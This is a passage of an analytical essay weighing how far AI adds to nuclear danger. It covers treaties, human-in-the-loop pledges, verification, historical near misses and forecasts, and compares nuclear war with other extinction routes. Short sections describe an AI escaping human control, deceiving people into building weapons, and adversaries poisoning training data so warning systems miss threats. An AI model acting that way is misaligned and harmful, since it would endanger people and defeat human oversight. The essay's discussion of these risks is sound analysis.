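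The Western objection is accurate but incomplete. The only benefits the Assembly mentioned were for disarmament, such as using AI to help verify it. But the Assembly also took note of promises that the United States, China, Britain and France had made, so three of those governments voted against a text that quoted their own words. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct. The resolution asked for more than most of them had promised, because it covered whole command systems and urged states to put the principle into practice.

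The American government was blunter about a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, and that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The explanation does not mention the nuclear resolution, but a government with that view is unlikely to accept UN oversight of its missile software.

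### The 2026 treaty conference and after

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The members meet every few years to review it. At the conference in New York in April and May 2026, several states asked for stronger wording on AI in nuclear command. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the conference president added a reference to AI risks to the draft in response. The final version did not mention AI in nuclear command. Rauf writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts, though this is one observer's account.

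The conference then ended without an agreed document for a different reason. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. Agreement would have produced no promise about AI, but it would have required the five recognised nuclear states to discuss their national reports face to face at the next conference, due in 2031, where others could have asked about AI. The review process does not cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states in any case, because India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty and North Korea says it has left.

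The United States and China have since gone a little further between themselves. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

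This is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war, but it is vaguer. In the remarks AsiaOne reports, Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or explain what counts as "major" or "involved". People were involved when a Patriot battery shot down a British plane in 2003, but they trusted the system. In the November coverage, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

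### What a human in the loop guarantees

Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon can engage only targets that a person has selected and authorised. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it can engage targets without their approval. Keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons ensures that a software error alone cannot cause a launch, and it gives someone the chance to doubt an alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

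The next table compares two of the American promises, read literally, with some ways a state might use AI.

| Arrangement | Human control over the decision (2024) | Human in the loop for informing and executing (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software launches on its own | Broken | Broken |
| Software launches unless a person stops it in time | Arguable | Broken |
| The president decides, and software fires the missiles without crews | Kept | Broken |
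| Software alone tells the president that an attack is under way | Kept | Broken |
| An officer approves the software's warning without checking it | Kept | Kept |
| Software drafts the president's options and an officer passes them on | Kept | Kept |

In the last two rows, AI could have a great deal of influence without breaking either promise. The officer who approves the warning may have no independent way to judge it and, because of automation bias, little inclination to try. Some errors would also be invisible to the officer, because a system that missed a threat would show no warning to question. Mennesson and Harjani warn that an enemy could tamper with a system's training data so that it ignored particular threats, and that this might go unnoticed until a crisis.

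The options given to decision-makers also matter. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive a list of options that was written by an algorithm and leaves out more creative solutions. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, for example, the fixed options on arms control omitted conditional cooperation, which models often proposed when they were free to do so. A president given a list without such a compromise might never consider it, even with full control of the decision.

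The statements in the first table also don't promise any leader a minimum time to decide. Suppose it takes four minutes to confirm a warning with a separate radar station. A president with only three minutes would have to decide without that confirmation, even though the state has kept a human in the loop.

### Why other states cannot easily check

Satellite photographs of a missile silo cannot show whether a computer inside needs a person's approval to launch. That requirement may depend on a few lines of code, which a state could change after inspectors left. Even an honest government has good reason to keep inspectors out, because anyone who could read the code might also find ways to disable the weapons. Decades after the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, outsiders do not know whether Russia's system is active.

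Inspectors would also need agreed definitions and limits to check against, and the Arms Control Association notes that states have none for AI in nuclear operations. As of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to carry out or enforce the principle they had endorsed.

A promise to leave the launch decision to humans needs the least verification, because most leaders want to keep that decision for themselves and have little reason to cheat. They have more reason to cheat on promises to limit AI in warning and planning, where it offers speed and a government may fear falling behind. Those uses are also the hardest to see from outside. Physical measures are easier to check. For example, a state that stores its warheads away from its missiles has to move them before it can launch, and satellites have some chance of detecting the movement.

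### Proposals for firmer limits

Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for instance, stop targeting software from planning an attack on a rival's missile bases until a senior officer approves it. Kimball fears that autonomous weapons could hit nuclear sites and provoke retaliation. He writes, without giving details, that India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan.

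One objection to a general ban on AI in nuclear forces is that it would also rule out useful applications. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities to improve the safety and security of the weapons, as well as planning and maintenance, provided that people still exercise judgement in critical decisions. A ban on specified functions, such as launching a weapon or declaring that an attack is under way, would avoid most of this objection. It would still be hard to verify, and commanders might switch off a safeguard during a war if they thought it put them at a disadvantage.

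The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working on more detailed proposals. They began the project, described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, because they found earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They plan to draw up a menu of specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises for American forces, and then ask experts on other countries whether the measures would work there. They have not yet published the menu. Starting with the United States makes sense because outsiders know most about its procedures, but the results may not suit a state with a different command system, which was part of Pakistan's complaint at the UN.

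Testing standards would not require a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists held workshops on AI and global risks, with more than 300 participants, and published its final recommendations in May 2026. These include stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review, tests of how people work with the system, and logs that record what the system did. After a false alarm, investigators could use these logs to see which readings the software had discarded. CNAS recommends setting criteria for exactly how and when people should be in the loop, which would give testers something definite to check.

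The main objection, which Mennesson and Harjani raise, is that such tests have to rely on simulations, and a system that does well in simulations may still struggle in actual operations. A state would also keep its results secret, so good results would reassure its own commanders more than its rivals. In response, Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use, and that these tools be independently audited. Governments would probably resist both measures on grounds of secrecy. The General Assembly's resolution asked only for voluntary information that would not harm national security, and still no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

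Longer decision times would help against false alarms of every kind without requiring states to inspect each other's software. Kimball wants governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A government that fears losing its silo missiles will object that waiting makes it more vulnerable. The United States and Russia also opposed a call at the treaty conference for states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise closely related to Kimball's second proposal.

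Crisis hotlines would let a leader ask whether a launch was a test, or explain that an AI system had malfunctioned. The Federation of American Scientists recommends better crisis communication, and CNAS wants the United States to pursue ways of managing crises with China and Russia, though it acknowledges that strained relations will make this difficult. A hotline also works only if the message reaches the right people, and Norway's notice of its rocket launch in 1995 did not reach the people who needed it.

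## The argument that humans, not AI, drive the nuclear danger

People have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 and have come close to nuclear war more than once, so keeping people in control would not make the weapons safe. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI is the main danger. People built the warheads, chose to keep some of them ready to fire within minutes, and hold the authority to launch them. The worst crises happened before modern AI existed. On this view, the danger is rising again because of wars, lapsed treaties and growing arsenals, all of which would remain without AI.

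### Crises before modern AI

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. Many of President John F. Kennedy's advisers first wanted to bomb them, and the military chiefs favoured an invasion as well. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued, then chose a naval blockade. He did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had about 100 tactical nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion. The crisis ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, partly in return for a secret American promise to remove similar missiles from Turkey.

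The most dangerous moment may have come on 27 October, when American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and one officer later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him. Accounts differ on the details, including whether this happened before or after the submarine surfaced. The charges were meant as a signal, and the United States had sent Moscow a description of its signals, but Soviet submarine captains said they never received it.

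Ankit Panda, in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), argues that the fundamental causes of the Cuban crisis were misperception, psychology, poor communication and badly run organisations, rather than the bomb itself. That fits the events on the submarine B-59 well, but without nuclear weapons a frightened captain could at worst have sunk a ship.

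In November 1983 NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack, and their forces in Eastern Europe put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert but advised against raising the American alert level. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack, so this is less clearly a near miss than the Cuban missile crisis.

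Computers played a part in the Soviet fears. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, released in 2015, the KGB used a computer model, primitive by today's standards, to judge whether the Soviet Union was becoming weak enough for the United States to risk a first strike. KGB officers abroad also felt obliged to report warning signs that they did not believe themselves, and their reports then seemed to confirm what Moscow already feared.

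Secrecy limits how much this history can prove. The public learned about the torpedo on B-59 only in 2002, forty years later. If AI has already contributed to a nuclear crisis, outsiders may not find out for decades.

### Ukraine, India and Pakistan

Vladimir Putin made nuclear threats over Ukraine to limit Western help for the country, a political choice that required no AI. Three days after invading in February 2022, he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. That September, with his army retreating, he threatened to use every available means to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing. American officials feared that Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon, and William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said the risk had been real.

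Russia has also used the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, against Ukraine. So far it has used only conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Anyone tracking an Oreshnik in flight cannot be sure which kind it carries. Better software would not remove this ambiguity, which comes from Russia's decision to build one missile for both purposes.

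In May 2025 India attacked Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. SIPRI reports that Indian strikes hit air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Leaders chose to start the fighting and, four days later, to stop it. But technology played a larger part than in the earlier crises. Both sides used drones, and forged media spread widely. SIPRI's account does not mention the autonomous weapons that Kimball says India used.

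### The end of New START

The loss of New START is the best evidence that today's danger has political causes. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. The estimates given earlier, of nearly 1,800 deployed warheads, are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one weapon. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries were left without a treaty limit on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Sobhan's *New START* (2026) reports that the United Nations warned that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades.

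The treaty had been in trouble since Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that Putin refused to resume unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. He said Russia would still respect the treaty's limits, and in September 2025 he offered to keep doing so for a year after it expired. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied by the deadline, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

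American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. Six days after the old treaty ended, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within its limits as long as the United States did. This restraint is better than nothing, but neither side has inspectors in the other's country to confirm it.

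Months of silence followed. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

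Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but wanted action on disarmament. He had hoped the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

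### Growing arsenals

Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025 and that the number deployed rose by about 100. Part of the increase comes from better information about Russia, so the real growth was smaller. Much larger increases are now possible because Russia and the United States have spare warheads and room for them on existing missiles and bombers. The table uses estimates from the Federation of American Scientists.

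| Weapons | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads, some only after several years | About 400 more |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds available |

If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed forces could nearly double. The Federation considers this highly unlikely, partly because a submarine with fully loaded missiles gives commanders fewer options for a limited attack. It expects gradual increases instead.

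Other states are expanding their nuclear arsenals too. China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by 2030. France ordered an increase in March 2026. North Korea has enough material for at least 30 warheads beyond the 60 it may already have assembled. In SIPRI's announcement, Korda also points to growing authoritarianism in some nuclear-armed states, whose leaders may not receive accurate information in a crisis. Officials who are afraid to report bad news can mislead a leader, just as faulty software can.

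These decisions have had little to do with AI so far, but they may lead to more military AI. The Federation expects Russia and the United States to respond to the loss of the treaty by investing more in AI, cyber weapons and missile defence, as well as in nuclear forces. Politics can also lead a state to automate. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in another paper from the Federation's 2026 collection, notes that the United States prepared for the possible death of its leaders by planning their succession and delegating authority to commanders. The Soviet Union had no clear line of succession and little trust between its civilian and military leaders, so it built Perimeter.

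### How AI affects the people who decide

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, from AI Frontiers, argues that leaders will keep the launch decision for themselves, but that AI is making them more likely to start a nuclear war. It gives three reasons.

The first is arms racing. China has deterred the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads, and before the First World War Germany threatened the British navy with 59 per cent as many new capital ships. Governments may doubt that a similar share of a rival's AI would be enough, because they fear that the leader could pull ahead permanently. That fear, even if exaggerated, makes each advance by a rival look like a possible catastrophe.

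The second is miscalculation, because governments cannot easily tell how well a rival's AI would work in battle. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and AI Frontiers argues that these errors contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. It also compares AI to the railways and fast-firing artillery of 1914. Leaders believed these gave an advantage to whoever attacked first, which hastened the decision to go to war, but in practice they favoured the defence.

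The third reason is machine speed. The essay's main example is hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre towards their targets and could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. This is the weakest of the three reasons. Satellites would still detect the rocket that launches a glider, so leaders would mainly lose time for radar to confirm the attack. Missiles from nearby submarines have given leaders just as little time since the Cold War. Soviet engineers also worked on gliders in the 1980s, so it is doubtful that modern AI is the main reason gliders exist.

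RUSI expects AI to change how people think about escalation. Its article describes hundreds of simulations in which a language model worked through a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger one in 2035. The model could draw on material about military doctrine, past crises and wargames. Nuclear use tended to begin when a country was about to lose the local war, well before its own survival was at stake. It usually remained limited and rarely brought a clear victory. The article presents these simulations as a way to expose hidden assumptions and argues that human judgement must remain central.

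The same simulations could also make leaders overconfident. A president who saw hundreds of simulated wars in which nuclear use stayed limited might conclude that a real one would stay limited too. But the model's information about nuclear war came from people who had never fought one, some of whom wrote doctrine on the assumption that it could be limited. RUSI itself warns that overconfidence in simple models leads to catastrophe. The agreement between its findings and the same researcher's tabletop exercises is not independent confirmation.

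### Whether a contributing cause is still a cause

The usual reply to the human-centred argument is that AI can be partly responsible for a war without starting it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett writes that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* similarly argues that AI amplifies the dangers of other technologies. The institute funded the Federation's work on the subject, so the two sources are not fully independent.

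The Federation's longer report describes how this might happen between two states. A software failure in one country could look to its rival like a deliberate threat. If both expected fast replies, a government that paused to check its information might appear weak. AI used to select targets for conventional strikes might pick a command post that also served nuclear forces, and the victim could see the attack as the start of a disarming strike. The Federation adds that leaders find it hard to reverse a decision once they have acted, even if they acted on an error. Wan (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, likewise thinks that military AI is changing ideas about escalation. These mechanisms are plausible, but they are not documented causes of a nuclear crisis. Long thinks that AI would add only modestly to the risk of false alarms, since existing warning systems are already highly automated.

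Without AI, the world would still have warheads on high alert, launch-on-warning policies and the war in Ukraine, and a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could happen again. Some dangers would disappear, such as false reports written by language models and the temptation to bomb a rival's AI programme. But the world would also lose any AI that caught errors in missile warnings.

Nuclear war could happen without AI but not without nuclear weapons, which is one point in favour of the argument that humans drive the danger. If the weapons were eliminated, AI could contribute only to a conventional war. The danger might return, because states would still know how to build the bomb and might race to do so in a crisis. Some defenders of deterrence would also expect more conventional wars while the weapons were gone.

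That does not settle what governments should do. A house fire needs oxygen, but investigators blame the faulty wiring because it is what changed and what an electrician could have fixed. Nuclear weapons are easier to eliminate than oxygen, but no nuclear-armed state seems likely to give them up soon. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said of giving them up, "It's not an easy thing to do".

Shares of blame need not add up to 100 per cent, though the two sides also sometimes argue as if they must. Suppose that the chance of a large nuclear war would be 0.5 per cent a year without AI, and that AI raises it to 0.6 per cent. Removing the weapons would eliminate all of the risk, and removing AI would eliminate a sixth of it. These shares add up to 117 per cent because removing either AI or the weapons would prevent the extra wars. Over 50 years, even this small increase in yearly risk would raise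 the chance of at least one such war from about 22 to 26 per cent.

People also decide whether to put AI into their armed forces, so in one sense humans are responsible for all the danger. This matters morally, because a leader should not be able to blame a machine for a war. But humans are responsible for every weapon and safety device in the same sense, so this does not help in deciding which to change first.

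### Arms control first or limits on AI first

The best place to start reducing the risk depends partly on how much AI multiplies it. The next table uses the same invented starting risk of 0.5 per cent a year. It assumes that better treaties and launch doctrines would halve the risk, and that strict limits on AI would remove all of AI's effect.

| Policy | Yearly risk if AI adds a fifth | Yearly risk if AI triples it |
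|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Arms control and safer launch doctrines | 0.3% | 0.75% |
| Strict limits on AI | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.25% |

On these assumptions, limits on AI do more good than arms control only if AI more than doubles the risk, which nobody has shown. If arms control could reduce the risk by only a tenth, limits on AI would do more good once AI raised the risk by just over 11 per cent. The choice therefore also depends on how much governments can reduce the risk through arms control.

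AI Frontiers argues that governments should reduce the incentives for arms races, teach leaders what AI can really do, and regulate hypersonic weapons before worrying about machines that launch missiles. Limits on weapons are easier to verify than limits on software. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal to monitor launchers and bombers by satellite, without sending inspectors into a hostile country.

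Politics is the main obstacle to this approach. Russia has said it will not discuss nuclear weapons separately from its wider relations with the United States, and China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) sees little sign that states can separate nuclear issues from their other disputes.

A government can limit its own use of AI without waiting for its rivals. One policy option in the Federation's 2026 collection would require new approval before a tool introduced for a supporting job, such as maintenance, could be used for a riskier one. But a state could adopt every such rule and still start a nuclear war through the kind of human error that nearly occurred on B-59.

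The two approaches overlap most clearly on measures that give people more time. At the Federation's roundtable, one panellist argued that slow human diplomacy can itself calm a crisis. Kennedy's six days of argument are a good example. The next table compares some of the main proposals.

| Measure | Protects against human error | Protects against AI error | Can one state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
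| Fewer warheads | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Yes, but unlikely without a treaty |
| Giving up launch on warning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storing warheads away from missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unlikely if rivals do not |
| Crisis hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| No AI in launch decisions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter tests of warning software | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Launch doctrine is therefore a better place to start than warhead numbers or AI alone, but changing it would not prevent the deliberate use of nuclear weapons, which American officials feared in Ukraine.

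The approaches can also conflict. Software that recognises missile launchers in satellite images could help verify a treaty without inspectors, and the Federation lists verification among the uses of AI to encourage. But the same software could help an attacker find those launchers. A strict ban would therefore remove a tool that arms control may need, while unrestricted use could make states afraid to let anyone count their missiles.

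## Nuclear war compared with other ways AI might cause extinction

Even if AI makes nuclear war much more likely, it could pose a greater risk of human extinction in another way. The main alternatives are engineered diseases, AI systems that escape human control, and deliberate damage to the climate.

| Route | Do the means exist now? | Main barriers | Could it kill everyone? | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
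| Nuclear war | Yes, with over 2,000 warheads on high alert | Codes, crews and leaders' reluctance | Probably not | Some extra chance of error, deception or escalation |
| Engineered pathogens | Partly | Designing, producing and spreading them, and reaching isolated people | Possibly | Expertise that few people have |
| Loss of control | No | AI is not yet capable enough, and people can still shut it down | Yes, but it might not | Everything, since the danger would not exist without it |
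| Deliberate climate damage | The gases exist, but not the factories to make enough of them | Production on a huge scale that monitoring stations could detect | Yes, with enough gas | Planning and concealment |

Of the four ways AI might cause extinction, nuclear war is the only one that could happen today with equipment already in place, but it also seems the least able to kill everyone. The claim that AI could threaten humanity through nuclear weapons is therefore stronger for the next few years, and for catastrophes that leave survivors, than it is for extinction.

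### RAND's comparison

RAND's 2025 study examined three methods and found nuclear weapons the least capable of causing human extinction, behind pathogens and changes to the climate. The study did not assess whether an AI would ever try to kill everyone, so the comparison reflects how close each method could come to causing extinction, not how likely an AI is to use it.

Writing in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill 99.99994 per cent. How widely the disease spread would matter even more than how deadly it was. If one person in 1,000 avoided infection, on a remote island or in a closed community, about 8 million people would survive however deadly the disease was. Vermeer and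 his colleagues thought that a combination of pathogens could kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. AI would still have to find a way to kill people in communities that had shut themselves off.

According to RAND, ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to cooler places, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

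Vermeer points out that 300 million tonnes is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but this comparison makes the task sound easier than it is. The world releases only about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most powerful of these gases, which insulates electrical equipment. Releasing 300 million tonnes at that rate would take more than 30,000 years. A programme to make it faster would also have to go unnoticed. In 2018 scientists reported that monitoring stations had detected an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Other scientists later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The plot RAND describes would involve more than 20,000 times as much gas as that annual rise.

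### Why bombs are harder to make than pathogens

AI could increase the nuclear danger by helping more states, or even terrorist groups, build nuclear weapons. The main obstacle is obtaining fissile material, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, neither of which occurs naturally in usable form.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type a bomb needs, and weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in enriched form as roughly enough for a first bomb. Producing that much takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, because some of the uranium-235 remains in the waste. It would also take a year with about 6,000 of Iran's earliest centrifuges, the machines that separate uranium-235 from the rest. A plutonium bomb requires a reactor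 and a plant to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel.

AI could help engineers with calculations or make an existing enrichment plant more efficient, but it can't replace the plant. Buildings, electricity use and purchases of specialised parts can reveal a programme. Stealing finished material would avoid most of this work, so guards and careful accounting for existing stocks matter a great deal. A state that already has enrichment plants would gain more from AI than a group starting with nothing.

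Unlike a nuclear weapon, a virus copies itself, so a small quantity could start an outbreak. Some dangerous work on pathogens uses equipment that many ordinary laboratories own, and the necessary skill is harder to obtain than the material. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to use anthrax as a weapon and failed, though its nerve gas attacks killed people in two cities. An AI system that could supply the missing expertise might remove a larger share of the difficulty of making a biological weapon than of making a nuclear one.

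That makes pathogens the more likely way for AI to give a small group a new weapon of mass destruction. But the group might still be unable to cause extinction. A disease that killed hundreds of millions of people would be far easier to produce than one that reached and killed everybody, and governments would respond with quarantines, vaccines and treatments.

### Loss of control

A system that had escaped human control could use any of the three methods RAND examined, or one nobody has thought of. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a 2025 reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced system should limit itself to those three. It also argues that such a system could hire or persuade people to spread a pathogen, whereas RAND thought the system would need capable robots.

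One reader of the reply answered that even a superhuman system would have limited tools, and asked for an example of another strategy. The group responded that a system in control of a population could order some people to kill others, or get a few people to build weapons by giving them a false reason. These strategies make the killing easier to explain, but they don't explain how the system would gain control of people everywhere, including those who used few computers.

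Loss of control over an AI system might also stop short of extinction, since the system might have no reason to kill people who could no longer interfere with it. But it could destroy humanity without hating people, for example by making the planet uninhabitable while transforming the environment to suit its own purposes. A hostile system that stayed in control could also keep looking for survivors, whereas nobody would be trying to kill the people left after a nuclear war.

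The argument that AI could escape human control depends on abilities that current AI systems lack, so it is much more speculative than the argument about nuclear war. But AI adds more to this risk than to the others, because the risk would not exist without AI, while states could fight a nuclear war or develop a biological weapon without it.

### The Lancet Commission's two threats

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of threats to human health between 2025 and 2100. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission singled out two threats as having "extinction potential": nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create new biological weapons. Natalia Kanem, who co-chaired the commission, said each carried a "non-zero risk of human extinction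 during this very century".

The commission took about three years and arranged 17 threats in a pyramid, with these two at the top. It chose the other 15, which include obesity, smoking and natural pandemics, by how much policy could reduce the loss of healthy life. For each threat, it estimated the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst future, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. It measured this difference in disability-adjusted life-years, each representing a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. To qualify, a threat needed a difference of more than a billion, equivalent to about two COVID-19 pandemics. The difference for obesity was 23.1 billion.

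This method could not produce odds for extinction because there is no historical record to build a model on. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) explains that the commission instead used a 2022 forecasting tournament. This was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by Ezra Karger and colleagues. The earlier rough estimates of the chance that a large nuclear war would end humanity came from the same tournament, so the commission's odds are not new evidence about either danger.

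The commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off the list because they are so unlikely before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", artificial organisms that immune systems might not recognise because their molecules are mirror images of those in natural organisms. Nobody has created such organisms yet, and the commission thought it too early to estimate their effects. If AI speeds up biological research, leaving out mirror life could make the biological danger look smaller than it is.

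The distinction between nuclear conflict and AI matters because the claim treats AI's danger as mostly a form of nuclear danger. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) describes what the commission listed under each. The commission's evidence on nuclear weapons includes 22 accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, before AI of the present kind existed. Under AI, Cribb lists engineered diseases, attacks on governments and financial systems, false information in areas such as medicine and food, and loss of control, but not nuclear war. The word "malicious" is misleading for loss of control, since a system could escape control without anyone intending harm.

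The commission also warned that threats can make one another worse, so listing AI and nuclear war under separate headings does not rule out a nuclear war triggered by AI. It does mean that if governments eliminated one danger, the other would remain. Cribb writes that AI experts and other forecasters together put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent. But Anderson gives much lower figures from the commission's report, and these match the tournament's results.

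### What forecasters expected in 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and involved 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on various risks. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. This is slightly looser than every human dying, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts, and the experts' column shows those of specialists in each subject.

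| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.4% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens cause extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but less than a fifth as likely to cause extinction. The experts also thought AI was more than five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They considered pathogens more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, while the superforecasters considered pathogens much less likely to do so.

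These figures are strong evidence against the claim. Both groups' estimates imply that nuclear war would make up less than a fifth of the extinction risk from AI, even if AI were responsible for every nuclear war that ended humanity. Many participants evidently had other routes to extinction in mind.

But the evidence is limited. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 12 nuclear experts answered the question about killing a tenth of humanity. The AI and nuclear experts were also different people, and specialists may have chosen their field because its dangers worried them.

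The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It happened in 2025. This error is a reason to give less weight to their low estimates of extinction risk from AI, though it does not prove those estimates wrong.

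### Newer surveys

Williams and colleagues ran a larger survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, and published it in October 2024. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800, so these are not forecasts of extinction, or even of a global catastrophe in the sense used here.

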